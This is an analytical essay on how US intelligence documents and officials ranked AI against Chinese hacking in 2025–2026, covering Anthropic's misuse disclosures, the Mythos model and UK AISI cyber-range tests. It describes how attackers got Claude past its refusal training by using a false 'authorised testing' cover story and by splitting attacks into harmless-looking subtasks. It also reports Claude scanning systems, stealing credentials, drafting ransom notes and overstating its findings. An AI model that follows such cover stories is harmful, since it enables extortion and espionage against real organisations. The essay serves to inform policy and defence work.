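By early 2026, official accounts of cyber threats mentioned AI, largely because of two disclosures by Anthropic. Before those disclosures, the public evidence mostly showed hackers using AI to help with routine tasks such as translation and fixing code.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, described the first case, in which a criminal stole data with Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs. The thefts potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, health-care providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen material included patients' records and a defence contractor's controlled documents.

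The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Claude then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped to collect passwords and sorted the stolen files. The criminal threatened to publish the files Claude had taken, instead of locking victims' computers as extortionists commonly do. Claude studied the victims' finances to suggest how much each could pay, and it wrote the ransom notes. Demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 and were occasionally higher.

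Anthropic did not say what percentage of the work Claude did. It described the model as both adviser and operator, and later wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop". It also did not say how many attempts failed or how many victims paid, so the case is better evidence of what one person could attempt with AI than of how often such attacks succeed. This appears to be the case Gabbard cited to the Senate in March 2026.

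The same publication included a Chinese case that drew less notice. Over nine months, a hacker or group whose methods resembled those of a Chinese state operation used Claude to attack targets in Vietnam, and appeared to have breached major telecoms providers and government databases. Claude wrote tools, analysed results and gave advice at almost every stage, but people carried out the attack themselves.

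### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In the second major case, Claude carried out much more of the attack. On 13 November, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about an operation it had detected in mid-September. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

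The hackers built a program that split an attack into small jobs and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked like routine technical work on its own. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company and were testing a client's defences. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but together these tactics got around the training for a while.

A person then chose a target. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them, and a person reviewed the findings before Claude could go further. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human part took two to ten minutes. With approval, Claude broke in, collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. At the end, people decided what to take away.

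Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second, much faster than people can work. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its public summary and corrected the error the next day.

Claude also made mistakes. It often overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This judgment applied to the models of 2025, and models improved a great deal over the following year.

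### Doubts about the evidence

Security specialists quickly questioned how much of this outsiders could check. Investigators who expose a hacking campaign usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attacking computers, that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Anthropic published none, and the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that defenders therefore had no way to tell whether the same group had attacked them.

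CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and others. The article also includes several outside criticisms. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the hackers' techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" that defenders could already detect. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to intervene.

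Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation, and that people did it. The 80–90% figure leaves out that labour because it covers only the tactical work of the intrusions. Klein called the campaign "not fully automatic" and thought it would have needed a team of about ten without AI. That estimate is probably more useful than the percentage, because it describes how much labour the hackers saved.

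Others doubted the claim of autonomy altogether. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get the models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that Anthropic hoped to shape regulation in its own favour. He told Senator Chris Murphy, who had reacted to the disclosure, that the senator was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", The Stack reported.

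Anthropic has an interest in persuading people that AI is powerful and that governments should take its dangers seriously. But the disclosure was also embarrassing, since it showed that hackers had used a cover story to get past the company's safeguards. Self-interest alone doesn't settle whether the account is accurate. Tentler's more general doubt has not held up, because by 2026 models could plainly do this kind of work, but Easterly's questions about this particular campaign remain open.

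The attribution to China also rests partly on evidence that Anthropic has withheld. The company said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations and a list of targets that would have suited the Ministry of State Security. The hackers also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop work during a Chinese holiday. Hackers from another country could imitate that schedule, so the overlaps and the targets are stronger clues.

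Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted the publicity, as a message to Washington. She may be right, but a simpler possibility is that the November group just wanted a good tool and accepted the risk of losing its accounts. In the Vietnamese case, an apparent Chinese state hacker had already used Claude for nine months, and attacking those targets sent no obvious message to Washington.

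### A Chinese threat and an AI threat at once

If Anthropic's attribution is right, the espionage campaign counts as both a China threat and an AI threat, because people working for the Chinese state chose the targets and Claude, an American AI model, provided much of the capability. Anthropic had forbidden this use of Claude, but Claude was following its users' directions, so the campaign was an AI-enabled attack, not unauthorised action by an AI agent.

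The case raised concerns about both China and AI, and people focused on whichever already worried them. In December 2025, Axios listed it among Chinese cyberattacks that the Trump administration had failed to answer publicly. LeCun's exchange with Murphy was about the regulation of AI companies.

The case also calls into question measuring the Chinese threat by headcount, as the director of the FBI did in January 2024. If one operator with an AI model can do the work of about ten people, headcount is a much less useful measure. AI would then make China a greater concern, but it would also make greater concerns of smaller states and criminals, who had been short of skilled hackers.

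Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its detection, but it could not punish a foreign government as Washington could, for example by sanctioning China's Ministry of State Security. Three weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, the Financial Times reported that the administration had shelved sanctions on the ministry over Salt Typhoon.

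## December 2025 to March 2026: how official documents rank AI and China

The White House published a new National Security Strategy in the same week that the Financial Times reported the shelved sanctions. The Pentagon's National Defense Strategy followed in January 2026, and a national cyber strategy in early March. On 18 March the intelligence agencies released their Annual Threat Assessment. These four documents give the fullest official ranking of threats from before the alarm over AI. China ranked lower than before in most of them, though not as a hacking threat. AI gained a chapter heading but did not displace China.

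### Three strategies that start at home

The National Security Strategy begins with American territory and borders. Its regional chapters cover the Western Hemisphere first and Asia second. It presents China mainly as an economic competitor whose trade with the United States needs rebalancing, and also as a military power that the United States must deter from attacking Taiwan. It treats AI mostly as a technology, like biotechnology and quantum computing, in which the administration wants American products and standards to lead. It devotes little space to cyber attacks.

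The National Defense Strategy has a similar order. It makes defending the homeland the Pentagon's first task and deterring China, through strength rather than confrontation, its second. The cyber strategy is a short list of aims, including changing adversaries' behaviour, protecting critical infrastructure and staying ahead in new technologies. It treats AI as something to secure against attackers and as a tool for American defenders.

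The intelligence agencies adopted some of this reasoning. In the foreword to the 2026 assessment, ODNI cited the National Security Strategy for the view that America's advantages make some threats to the homeland "less acute". It listed the country's military, its nuclear deterrent and the "vast oceans" between it and the other great powers. It also urged readers to be cautious about thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens the United States.

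That advice is sensible for invasion but much less helpful for hacking. The Volt Typhoon hackers reached a small Massachusetts utility from the other side of the Pacific, and an AI agent that goes astray in an American data centre would already be inside the country. A ranking that starts from geography will probably rate both dangers too low.

### What the March assessment put first

The 2026 assessment has three parts, covering the homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors" (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*). The homeland part opens with the agencies' "top concerns" for the coming year: transnational organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, major power competition, and weapons of mass destruction.

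The list doesn't include AI or hacking, and it refers to China only implicitly, as a party to "major power competition". It covers only the homeland, but nothing else in the document comes closer to a full ranking of dangers.

China appears throughout the homeland section. It is a main source of the chemicals that Mexican cartels turn into fentanyl, though the agencies saw "noticeable improvement" and credited Beijing with new controls after the Busan meeting. It is also one of five countries working on missiles that can reach the United States and has a modest presence in the Arctic.

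The second part opens with a section on AI, about a page long. Hacking comes in the third part, after military conflict and space. A reader going by the contents page would conclude that the agencies now worried more about AI than about hackers.

The AI section itself doesn't support this, because most of it is about technological leadership. The agencies wrote about the advantage of moving first, the importance of advanced chips, and China, which they called "the most capable competitor". They also noted that armies had used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. They mentioned hacking in only one clause, writing that AI could influence offensive and defensive cyber operations.

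The passages on control are nearly as brief. In one sentence, the agencies call it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. In another, they ask for careful engineering to reduce the risk of AI autonomy in the government's own systems before defence and intelligence bodies deploy them widely. They cite no case of an AI system acting against its users' wishes and don't say how likely one is.

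The AI section is mostly about rivalry with China. It gives a few lines in total to AI-enabled attacks and unauthorised actions by AI agents, the two kinds of AI risk that could compete with Chinese hacking for attention.

The agencies did not mention AI in the cyber section. They listed the familiar threats of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups (criminals who lock or steal data and demand payment). China came first as "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to government, business and critical infrastructure networks. The agencies wrote that both China and Russia were continuing their pre-positioning.

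The most authoritative public account of cyber threats in March 2026 treated AI and Chinese hacking as separate subjects. This is odd, since Anthropic had announced four months earlier that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. Months of drafting may explain the omission, or the agencies may have been unwilling to repeat a company's attribution as their own.

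### Three editions compared

The 2024 edition came out under President Biden and the other two under President Trump.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's cyber rank | Most active and persistent threat | Most active and persistent threat | Most active and persistent threat |
| Chinese campaigns named | None, but one described | Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon | None |
| Where China appears | First chapter, seven pages | Seven pages, after criminals and terrorists | About three pages in the Asia chapter, plus passages elsewhere |
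| AI's place | Inside a technology section on page 30 | No heading of its own | Own section on page 12, ahead of cyber |
| Foreign disinformation | Separate passages on China and Russia | Covered, with a mention of Russian deepfakes | One item in a list of Russia's tools |

China's rank as a cyber threat did not change. Apart from a clause about Russia, the 2026 sentence on China's cyber threat is nearly identical to the one ODNI published in 2024. If AI had displaced China as the leading cyber threat, that sentence should have changed.

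The agencies did become vaguer about what Chinese hackers had done. In 2024 they left out the name Volt Typhoon, which CISA, the NSA and the FBI had been using publicly since May 2023, but described an operation that was probably meant to prepare attacks on infrastructure in Guam. They also said that if Beijing thought a major war was near, it might strike American infrastructure to slow decisions in Washington, cause panic and hold up the movement of troops.

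The 2026 edition is less specific. The agencies wrote that China "has shown its ability to compromise U.S. infrastructure" for espionage and for advantage in a conflict. They didn't say whose infrastructure had been compromised or whether the hackers still had access.

The same cyber section describes an Iranian case in some detail, so a general preference for brevity doesn't explain the missing Chinese names. On 11 March, three days before the agencies' information cutoff, a group linked to Iran claimed an attack on an American medical technology company. The agencies reported that the group said it had erased 200,000 systems and taken 50 terabytes of data. The United States was at war with Iran that month and had a trade truce with China. This could explain why the section gives more detail about Iran, but it doesn't prove that anyone removed the Chinese names for the sake of the truce.

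The forecast of what Chinese hackers might do in a war also became milder. In 2026, the agencies wrote that if the United States intervened in a conflict over Taiwan, Chinese cyber attacks would probably cause it "significant but recoverable disruptions" to transport. They also judged that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification. In 2024, officials had explained Volt Typhoon largely by reference to Taiwan. An official who thinks an invasion is some way off has less reason to treat the hackers' access as urgent, even if that access is unchanged.

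AI's place in the threat assessment changed with each of the three editions. In 2024 the agencies discussed it under disruptive technology, near the back, but they also mentioned it repeatedly in the chapter on China, reporting that the Chinese military was studying AI for missile guidance and target detection, Chinese spies were using it to improve their data analysis, and Chinese propagandists were experimenting with generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) had only countries and types of criminals and terrorists as headings in its contents list, so it covered AI within those chapters. The 2026 edition gave AI a heading again, much closer to the front.

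Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found no meaningful mention in the 2026 report of AI's role in election interference or propaganda, which had drawn much comment at the 2024 hearing. The article links the omission to two years of efforts by Republicans and the Trump administration to dismantle work against misinformation. The 2026 report still gave several paragraphs to terrorist propaganda.

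Changes between editions of the assessment do not always reflect changes in danger. Chinese and Russian propagandists did not give up AI between 2024 and 2026. A subject can leave the assessment because an administration has lost interest in it, and can presumably enter because an administration has become interested.

### What Gabbard told Congress

Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, went somewhat further on AI than the written assessment, whose cyber section had not linked AI to hacking. In her statement to the Senate on 18 March, which ODNI (2026) published, she said that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain" and that attackers and defenders would both use it to work faster and more effectively.

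On the day the assessment was published, the agencies' director also discussed hacking first, then the Arctic, then AI, whereas the assessment puts AI before cyber. The agencies therefore probably did not mean the printed order as a judgment that AI was the greater danger.

She was softer on China than the assessment she was presenting. She ranked China level with Russia in hacking, and where the assessment described both countries as continuing their research "and pre-positioning efforts", she mentioned only the research. She did say in general terms that foreign hackers wanted to "create options for future disruption". She had been blunter in her March 2025 testimony, published by ODNI, when she told senators that Beijing was pre-positioning ways to attack in a conflict and named Salt Typhoon.

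The 2025 testimony also described China as "our most capable strategic competitor", without limiting this to any field. In 2026, Gabbard called China the most capable competitor in AI. The narrower phrase could reflect the warmer diplomacy of that spring, when she was praising President Trump's talks with President Xi for "win-win outcomes". But AI was the field in which she still ranked China first without qualification, so her concern about AI was partly a concern about China.

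One passage did treat AI as a danger regardless of which country leads in it. "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.," the written statement says, the widespread adoption of AI "poses risks". The sentence makes better sense with a "not" after "does", which may have been left out by mistake. When Gabbard spoke to the House Intelligence Committee the next day, she omitted the clause about China and called the risks "serious", according to the transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026). She also repeated her warning about machines that might act against Americans' interests, but gave no example in either statement.

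Gabbard's one example of AI in hacking was the August 2025 extortion case. She referred only to "cyber actors", both in her written statement and in the House transcript. Anthropic, which discovered the case, had described a criminal using Claude to extort money and had not blamed any government. Defense One wrongly reported that Gabbard had described a "China-run" operation. It most likely confused the case with the espionage campaign of November 2025, which Anthropic did attribute to a Chinese state group.

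The DNI described criminals using AI. Naming China as the culprit is an easy mistake, but it changes the meaning of her testimony, because she would then have been telling Congress that the United States' leading cyber adversary was using AI in its attacks. The Chinese case was available to her and would have been more alarming, but she didn't use it in either prepared statement.

### "A top global threat"

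Defense One's headline, which claimed that the agencies had elevated AI to a top global threat, is an example of how the assessment was overstated. The article itself is more careful, calling AI a "major subtheme" that "resists easy categorization", because the agencies treated it less as an actor than as something that affects all the other threats. That description is fair but hard to fit into a headline, and a reader who saw only the headline would probably imagine a list with AI near the top and China somewhere below.

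The agencies left AI off their list of top concerns and ranked China highest among cyber threats. *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (Kozlowskyj, 2026), a paper for the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, a British research group, says the agencies presented a technological contest between states, with AI and quantum computing central to national security and China as America's most prominent competitor. That reading is defensible, but it overstates the place of technology in the agencies' document, which gives AI and quantum computing about two of its more than 30 pages.

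In March 2025, *Cartels placed atop global threat list* (Bertuca, 2025) reported in Inside Defense that drug cartels were the administration's first concern, followed by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This order matched the contents page of that year's threat assessment, and Gabbard said much the same in her spoken remarks. No comparable statement exists for AI in 2026.

### The critics

Some of the strongest objections came from people who wanted a tougher line on China. In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, called the assessment "sharper and more strategically sound" than the intelligence analysis in the two national strategies and rated its account of the cyber landscape highly. But they objected that the agencies hedged on the most pressing matters,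 including specific hacking operations then under way and the most likely form of a crisis over Taiwan.

The missing campaign names are a clear example of that hedging. A utility manager can't work out what to look for from a statement that China is "active and persistent." But CISA and the NSA had already published detailed technical warnings about both campaigns, and a yearly summary for Congress would not have replaced them. The omission probably reduced the hacks' political visibility more than it reduced defenders' knowledge of them.

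Montgomery and Yang also praised the agencies for treating AI and quantum computing as "force multipliers" for adversaries and for connecting them to the defence of critical infrastructure. This praise seems generous. The technology section explains that a quantum computer could break the encryption that protects financial and health data, but its discussion of AI barely mentions hacking and leaves out power stations and water plants.

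A second criticism concerned Taiwan. The Washington Times (2026) quoted Captain Fanell, who had worked in US intelligence for nearly 30 years, as calling it "blatantly wrong" to say that the Chinese Communist Party has no plan to take Taiwan. He blamed analysts who believe in engagement with China and who, in his view, have long held the post responsible for that part of the assessment. The agencies had written only that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027. They added that the Chinese military was still developing plans to take the island by force if ordered to.

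Fanell's explanation, though, competes with the usual one. If career analysts softened the passages on China, the White House may have had less to do with it than the timing of the truce suggests. The published text doesn't show which of them did. But analysts who had supposedly held the post for years would also have shaped the 2024 and 2025 editions, which were more specific about Chinese hacking, so something else must have changed by 2026.

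The agencies had also dropped the separate chapters on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Russia Matters' *US Intel on Russia* (2026), which traces the treatment of Moscow, notes this change and suggests that the 2025 edition perhaps covered Russia more comprehensively. The new regional chapters contain a one-page "strategic overview" of each country, or something close to it, but the agencies' views on China are now spread across the sections on drugs, missiles, the Arctic, AI, space, hacking and Asia.

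OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment* defended the agencies' caution, arguing that the assessment is a consensus document, not a public warning or a strategy, and that ranking adversaries by a threat score would help neither the agencies nor the public. The argument has some merit, since a single score would have to combine Chinese hacking with Russian nuclear weapons. But the agencies still chose to rank some threats. They listed top concerns for the homeland, named China the leading cyber threat and said it had "eclipsed Russia" as America's main competitor in space. They also stopped naming the hacks behind the cyber ranking, which reluctance to score adversaries doesn't explain.

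### Did AI push China down, or did the homeland?

Between 2025 and 2026, the document added a section on AI and stopped giving China its own chapter. These changes probably had different causes, although they look as if AI displaced China.

China's drop in the Annual Threat Assessment's ranking began too early for AI to have caused it. China had the first chapter in 2024, but the March 2025 edition put criminals and terrorists first and had no heading for AI. The 2026 edition put homeland threats first, following the National Security Strategy, as Gabbard acknowledged. The 2025 edition had already moved in that direction.

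The page counts fit the same explanation. Criminals and terrorists took up about four pages at the front of the 2025 edition, and the homeland section of the 2026 edition takes up about seven. AI got about one page. The four countries also all lost their chapters at the same time, which a new layout explains better than a new worry about AI does.

The layout also makes China's fall look steeper than it was. In 2024 the seven pages on China included passages on technology, nuclear weapons, space and hacking. By 2026 those subjects had their own sections, each of which features China prominently. Part of the material once listed under "China" is now listed under "AI", although much of it is still about Beijing's ambitions. The agencies had mostly moved the same concern to a different page, so counting headings would overstate AI's rise as well.

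Some of the material on China was dropped rather than moved. Chinese influence operations and Chinese intelligence gathering each had a passage in 2024, but neither has a section in 2026, and the names of the hacking campaigns don't reappear anywhere else. AI can't explain these omissions, since the AI section doesn't cover those subjects. The trade truce is a more plausible explanation. In their overview of China, the agencies wrote that Beijing was "prioritizing a productive, stable economic relationship" with the United States, and they cited the Busan agreement as evidence that rivals could cooperate.

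AI's standing does seem to have risen. The agencies chose to put technology directly after the homeland, ahead of war, space, hacking and nuclear weapons. Gabbard's warnings about human control were also new in emphasis; in her 2025 testimony, she had mentioned AI only as one of several industries in which China wanted to compete. Someone in the intelligence agencies or the White House evidently thought AI deserved more attention. But AI's rise did not cause China's decline, which happened at the same time.

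It is hard to say how far the agencies would have taken this a few weeks later. They used only information received by 14 March, and Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking skill alarmed officials, in April. The public evidence behind Gabbard's forecast that AI would accelerate cyber threats was therefore a criminal's use of an older model seven months earlier. With another month of evidence, the agencies could hardly have left AI out of the cyber section.

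## April to July 2026: Claude Mythos and the alarm among officials

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, about three weeks after the intelligence agencies published their Annual Threat Assessment. It was a general-purpose model, but it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Over the next three months American officials spoke about AI and hacking with an urgency that the assessment had lacked. In their reported remarks they called the new models a serious danger but did not rank them above China.

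### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers don't know about, so no patch exists for it. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all the zero-days without human guidance and had also written many exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

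The company described three examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. The Linux case is probably the most worrying, because flaws that are nearly harmless separately can be dangerous together, and few people have the skill to combine them.

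Developers had already fixed all three, so outsiders could examine the patches. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later what it had known in April. This was better evidence than the company had offered for the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, when it published no technical traces. Outsiders still had to take Anthropic's word for the total of "thousands", because it could not safely describe unfixed flaws.

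A model like this would help Chinese hackers more with breaking into networks than with what they do afterward. The Volt Typhoon group sometimes broke in through undiscovered flaws, known as zero-days, and a state with such a model could find many more of them. Once inside, the group relied on stolen passwords, which takes patience and very few exploits. Criminals might gain more than state hackers, because they have seldom been able to afford zero-days.

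### Who received access

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, called Mythos Preview "extremely autonomous" and compared its skills to those of an advanced security researcher. Anthropic would not release the model publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous of those skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The company planned to try the safeguards first on a less risky model.

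Anthropic also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it gave defenders early access to the model. Its 11 launch partners were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. US intelligence agencies also tested the model, but CISA did not get early access.

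The head start was bound to be short. On the day of the announcement, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, which it also planned to limit to a small group. In June, Anthropic released a restricted version of its next Mythos model to the public as Fable 5, and within days the administration used export controls against both. By August, Anthropic was making Mythos 5 available through its security product, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October, it opened its most capable models to security professionals who passed its checks.

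Anthropic's announcement of the model, which did most to raise the alarm about AI, was also partly a warning about foreign governments. It listed China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as states whose hackers had threatened infrastructure, and argued that the model's abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". As an American AI company, Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

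### Britain's tests on simulated networks

The best public check on these claims came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It published its first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could solve any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

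Because a puzzle tests one skill at a time and a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines, AISI also built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through by itself. In one range, The Last Ones, the model had to take over a company network in 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it averaged 22 across its attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

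Another range, Cooling Tower, focused on systems that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. A newer version completed the range a month later, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

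| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
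| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April result was narrower than much of the alarm suggested. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. The test ranges had no active defenders, and triggering security alerts carried no penalty. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

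The speed of improvement was harder to dismiss. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster rate. In May it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

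### Zero Energy

AISI's next results suggested that progress had not stalled. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, described the institute's hardest range yet, which imitates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it left none in this one, so a model had to discover its own way through.

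Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every run they completed. An unrelated technical fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The most widely repeated figure, 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Some coverage compared it with the five months people had spent building the Zero Energy range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out, that was time spent on construction, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster the model is than a human attacker.

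AISI also thought the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the broad goal. AISI's evidence mainly concerns the second ability.

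The test had several limits. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, so a customer asking the released model for the same help should not expect the same result. The range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems, real users or internet connection, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search.

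AISI also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a foothold. The next version will have separate tests for breaking in from outside and for moving around once inside.

The extra access makes the result weaker evidence of what a criminal starting without any access could do. It matters less for a state such as China, whose hackers already have footholds in American networks and often have working passwords. But those hackers depend on going unnoticed, and a range without human defenders can't measure whether a model would stay hidden. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

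Peter Haigh of the NCSC responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra test only in November, so none of this can explain the American alarm of the spring and summer. Officials in June had the much weaker results from April and May, Anthropic's own claims, and whatever their agencies had found in private.

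### What Senator Warner said about classified systems

One of those private tests led to a claim by Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and that this had taken hours instead of weeks. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and Cyber Command.

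The Economist quoted the remark, and social media users soon spread it as news that the NSA had confirmed a breach, though no outsider had broken in. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests together, through the programme that gave defenders early access to the model. In KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, the official also gives a milder account than Warner, saying that Mythos had identified certain flaws in highly secure systems within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

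The two accounts differ greatly, because someone can find a flaw in a system without breaking into it. Warner may have compressed what Rudd told him, or the official may have described only part of the exercise. Both accounts reached the public second-hand or anonymously. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the Associated Press.

Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, citing the International Business Times, said the exercise was carried out by red teams, who attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points. It quoted Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, as saying it would be "a mistake to read that literally". Joshi, who did not claim to have seen the test, thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", and regretted leaving out such caveats.

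The published accounts omit the most important detail, which is what access the testers started with. Agencies generally keep classified networks apart from the public internet, so the testers presumably placed the model, or people using it, inside those networks. If so, the exercise is weak evidence of whether a foreign hacker with Mythos could have got in from abroad. The accounts also omit how many systems the testers tried, how much people helped the model, and whether it obtained any secrets.

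The evidence supports only the conclusion that intelligence agencies used Mythos to look for weaknesses in some of their most secure systems, and that it found some within hours. This is still serious, because a patient spy service with a comparable model and access to the network might find the same flaws. However, the agencies found them first and could start to fix them.

Warner had a reason to choose the starkest version: he was arguing that developers should have to let the government test advanced models before release. The executive order that President Trump had signed earlier that month made such tests voluntary. In the reported remarks, Warner did not compare AI with China. Rudd had made no public statement that could be read as a ranking, only a private one that Warner repeated.

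### Other officials, and the first AI-built criminal exploit

A CIA official had spoken in similar but less dramatic terms a month earlier. Dan Richard, associate deputy director of the agency's Digital Innovation Directorate, called Mythos a "reflection point" (probably meaning "inflection point") for agencies that handle sensitive data, as Jamison (2026) reported in *CIA, Industry Officials Warn Advanced AI Models Reshaping Federal Cybersecurity*. Richard also saw a chance to automate the response to attacks, and stressed that private companies run about 80% of the country's critical infrastructure.

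Richard called the change important but did not rank it against any country. The setting also matters, because Richard was speaking at a conference held by Qualys, a security software company whose chief executive told the same audience that agencies should automate the repair of flaws.

In early June, Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, told a House subcommittee on cybersecurity that the company had recently found evidence of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, the first such report. IANS's *AI Cyber Risks, China Concerns Dominate US Hearing* (2026) does not identify the criminals, the software or the AI model, or indicate whether the exploit caused any damage.

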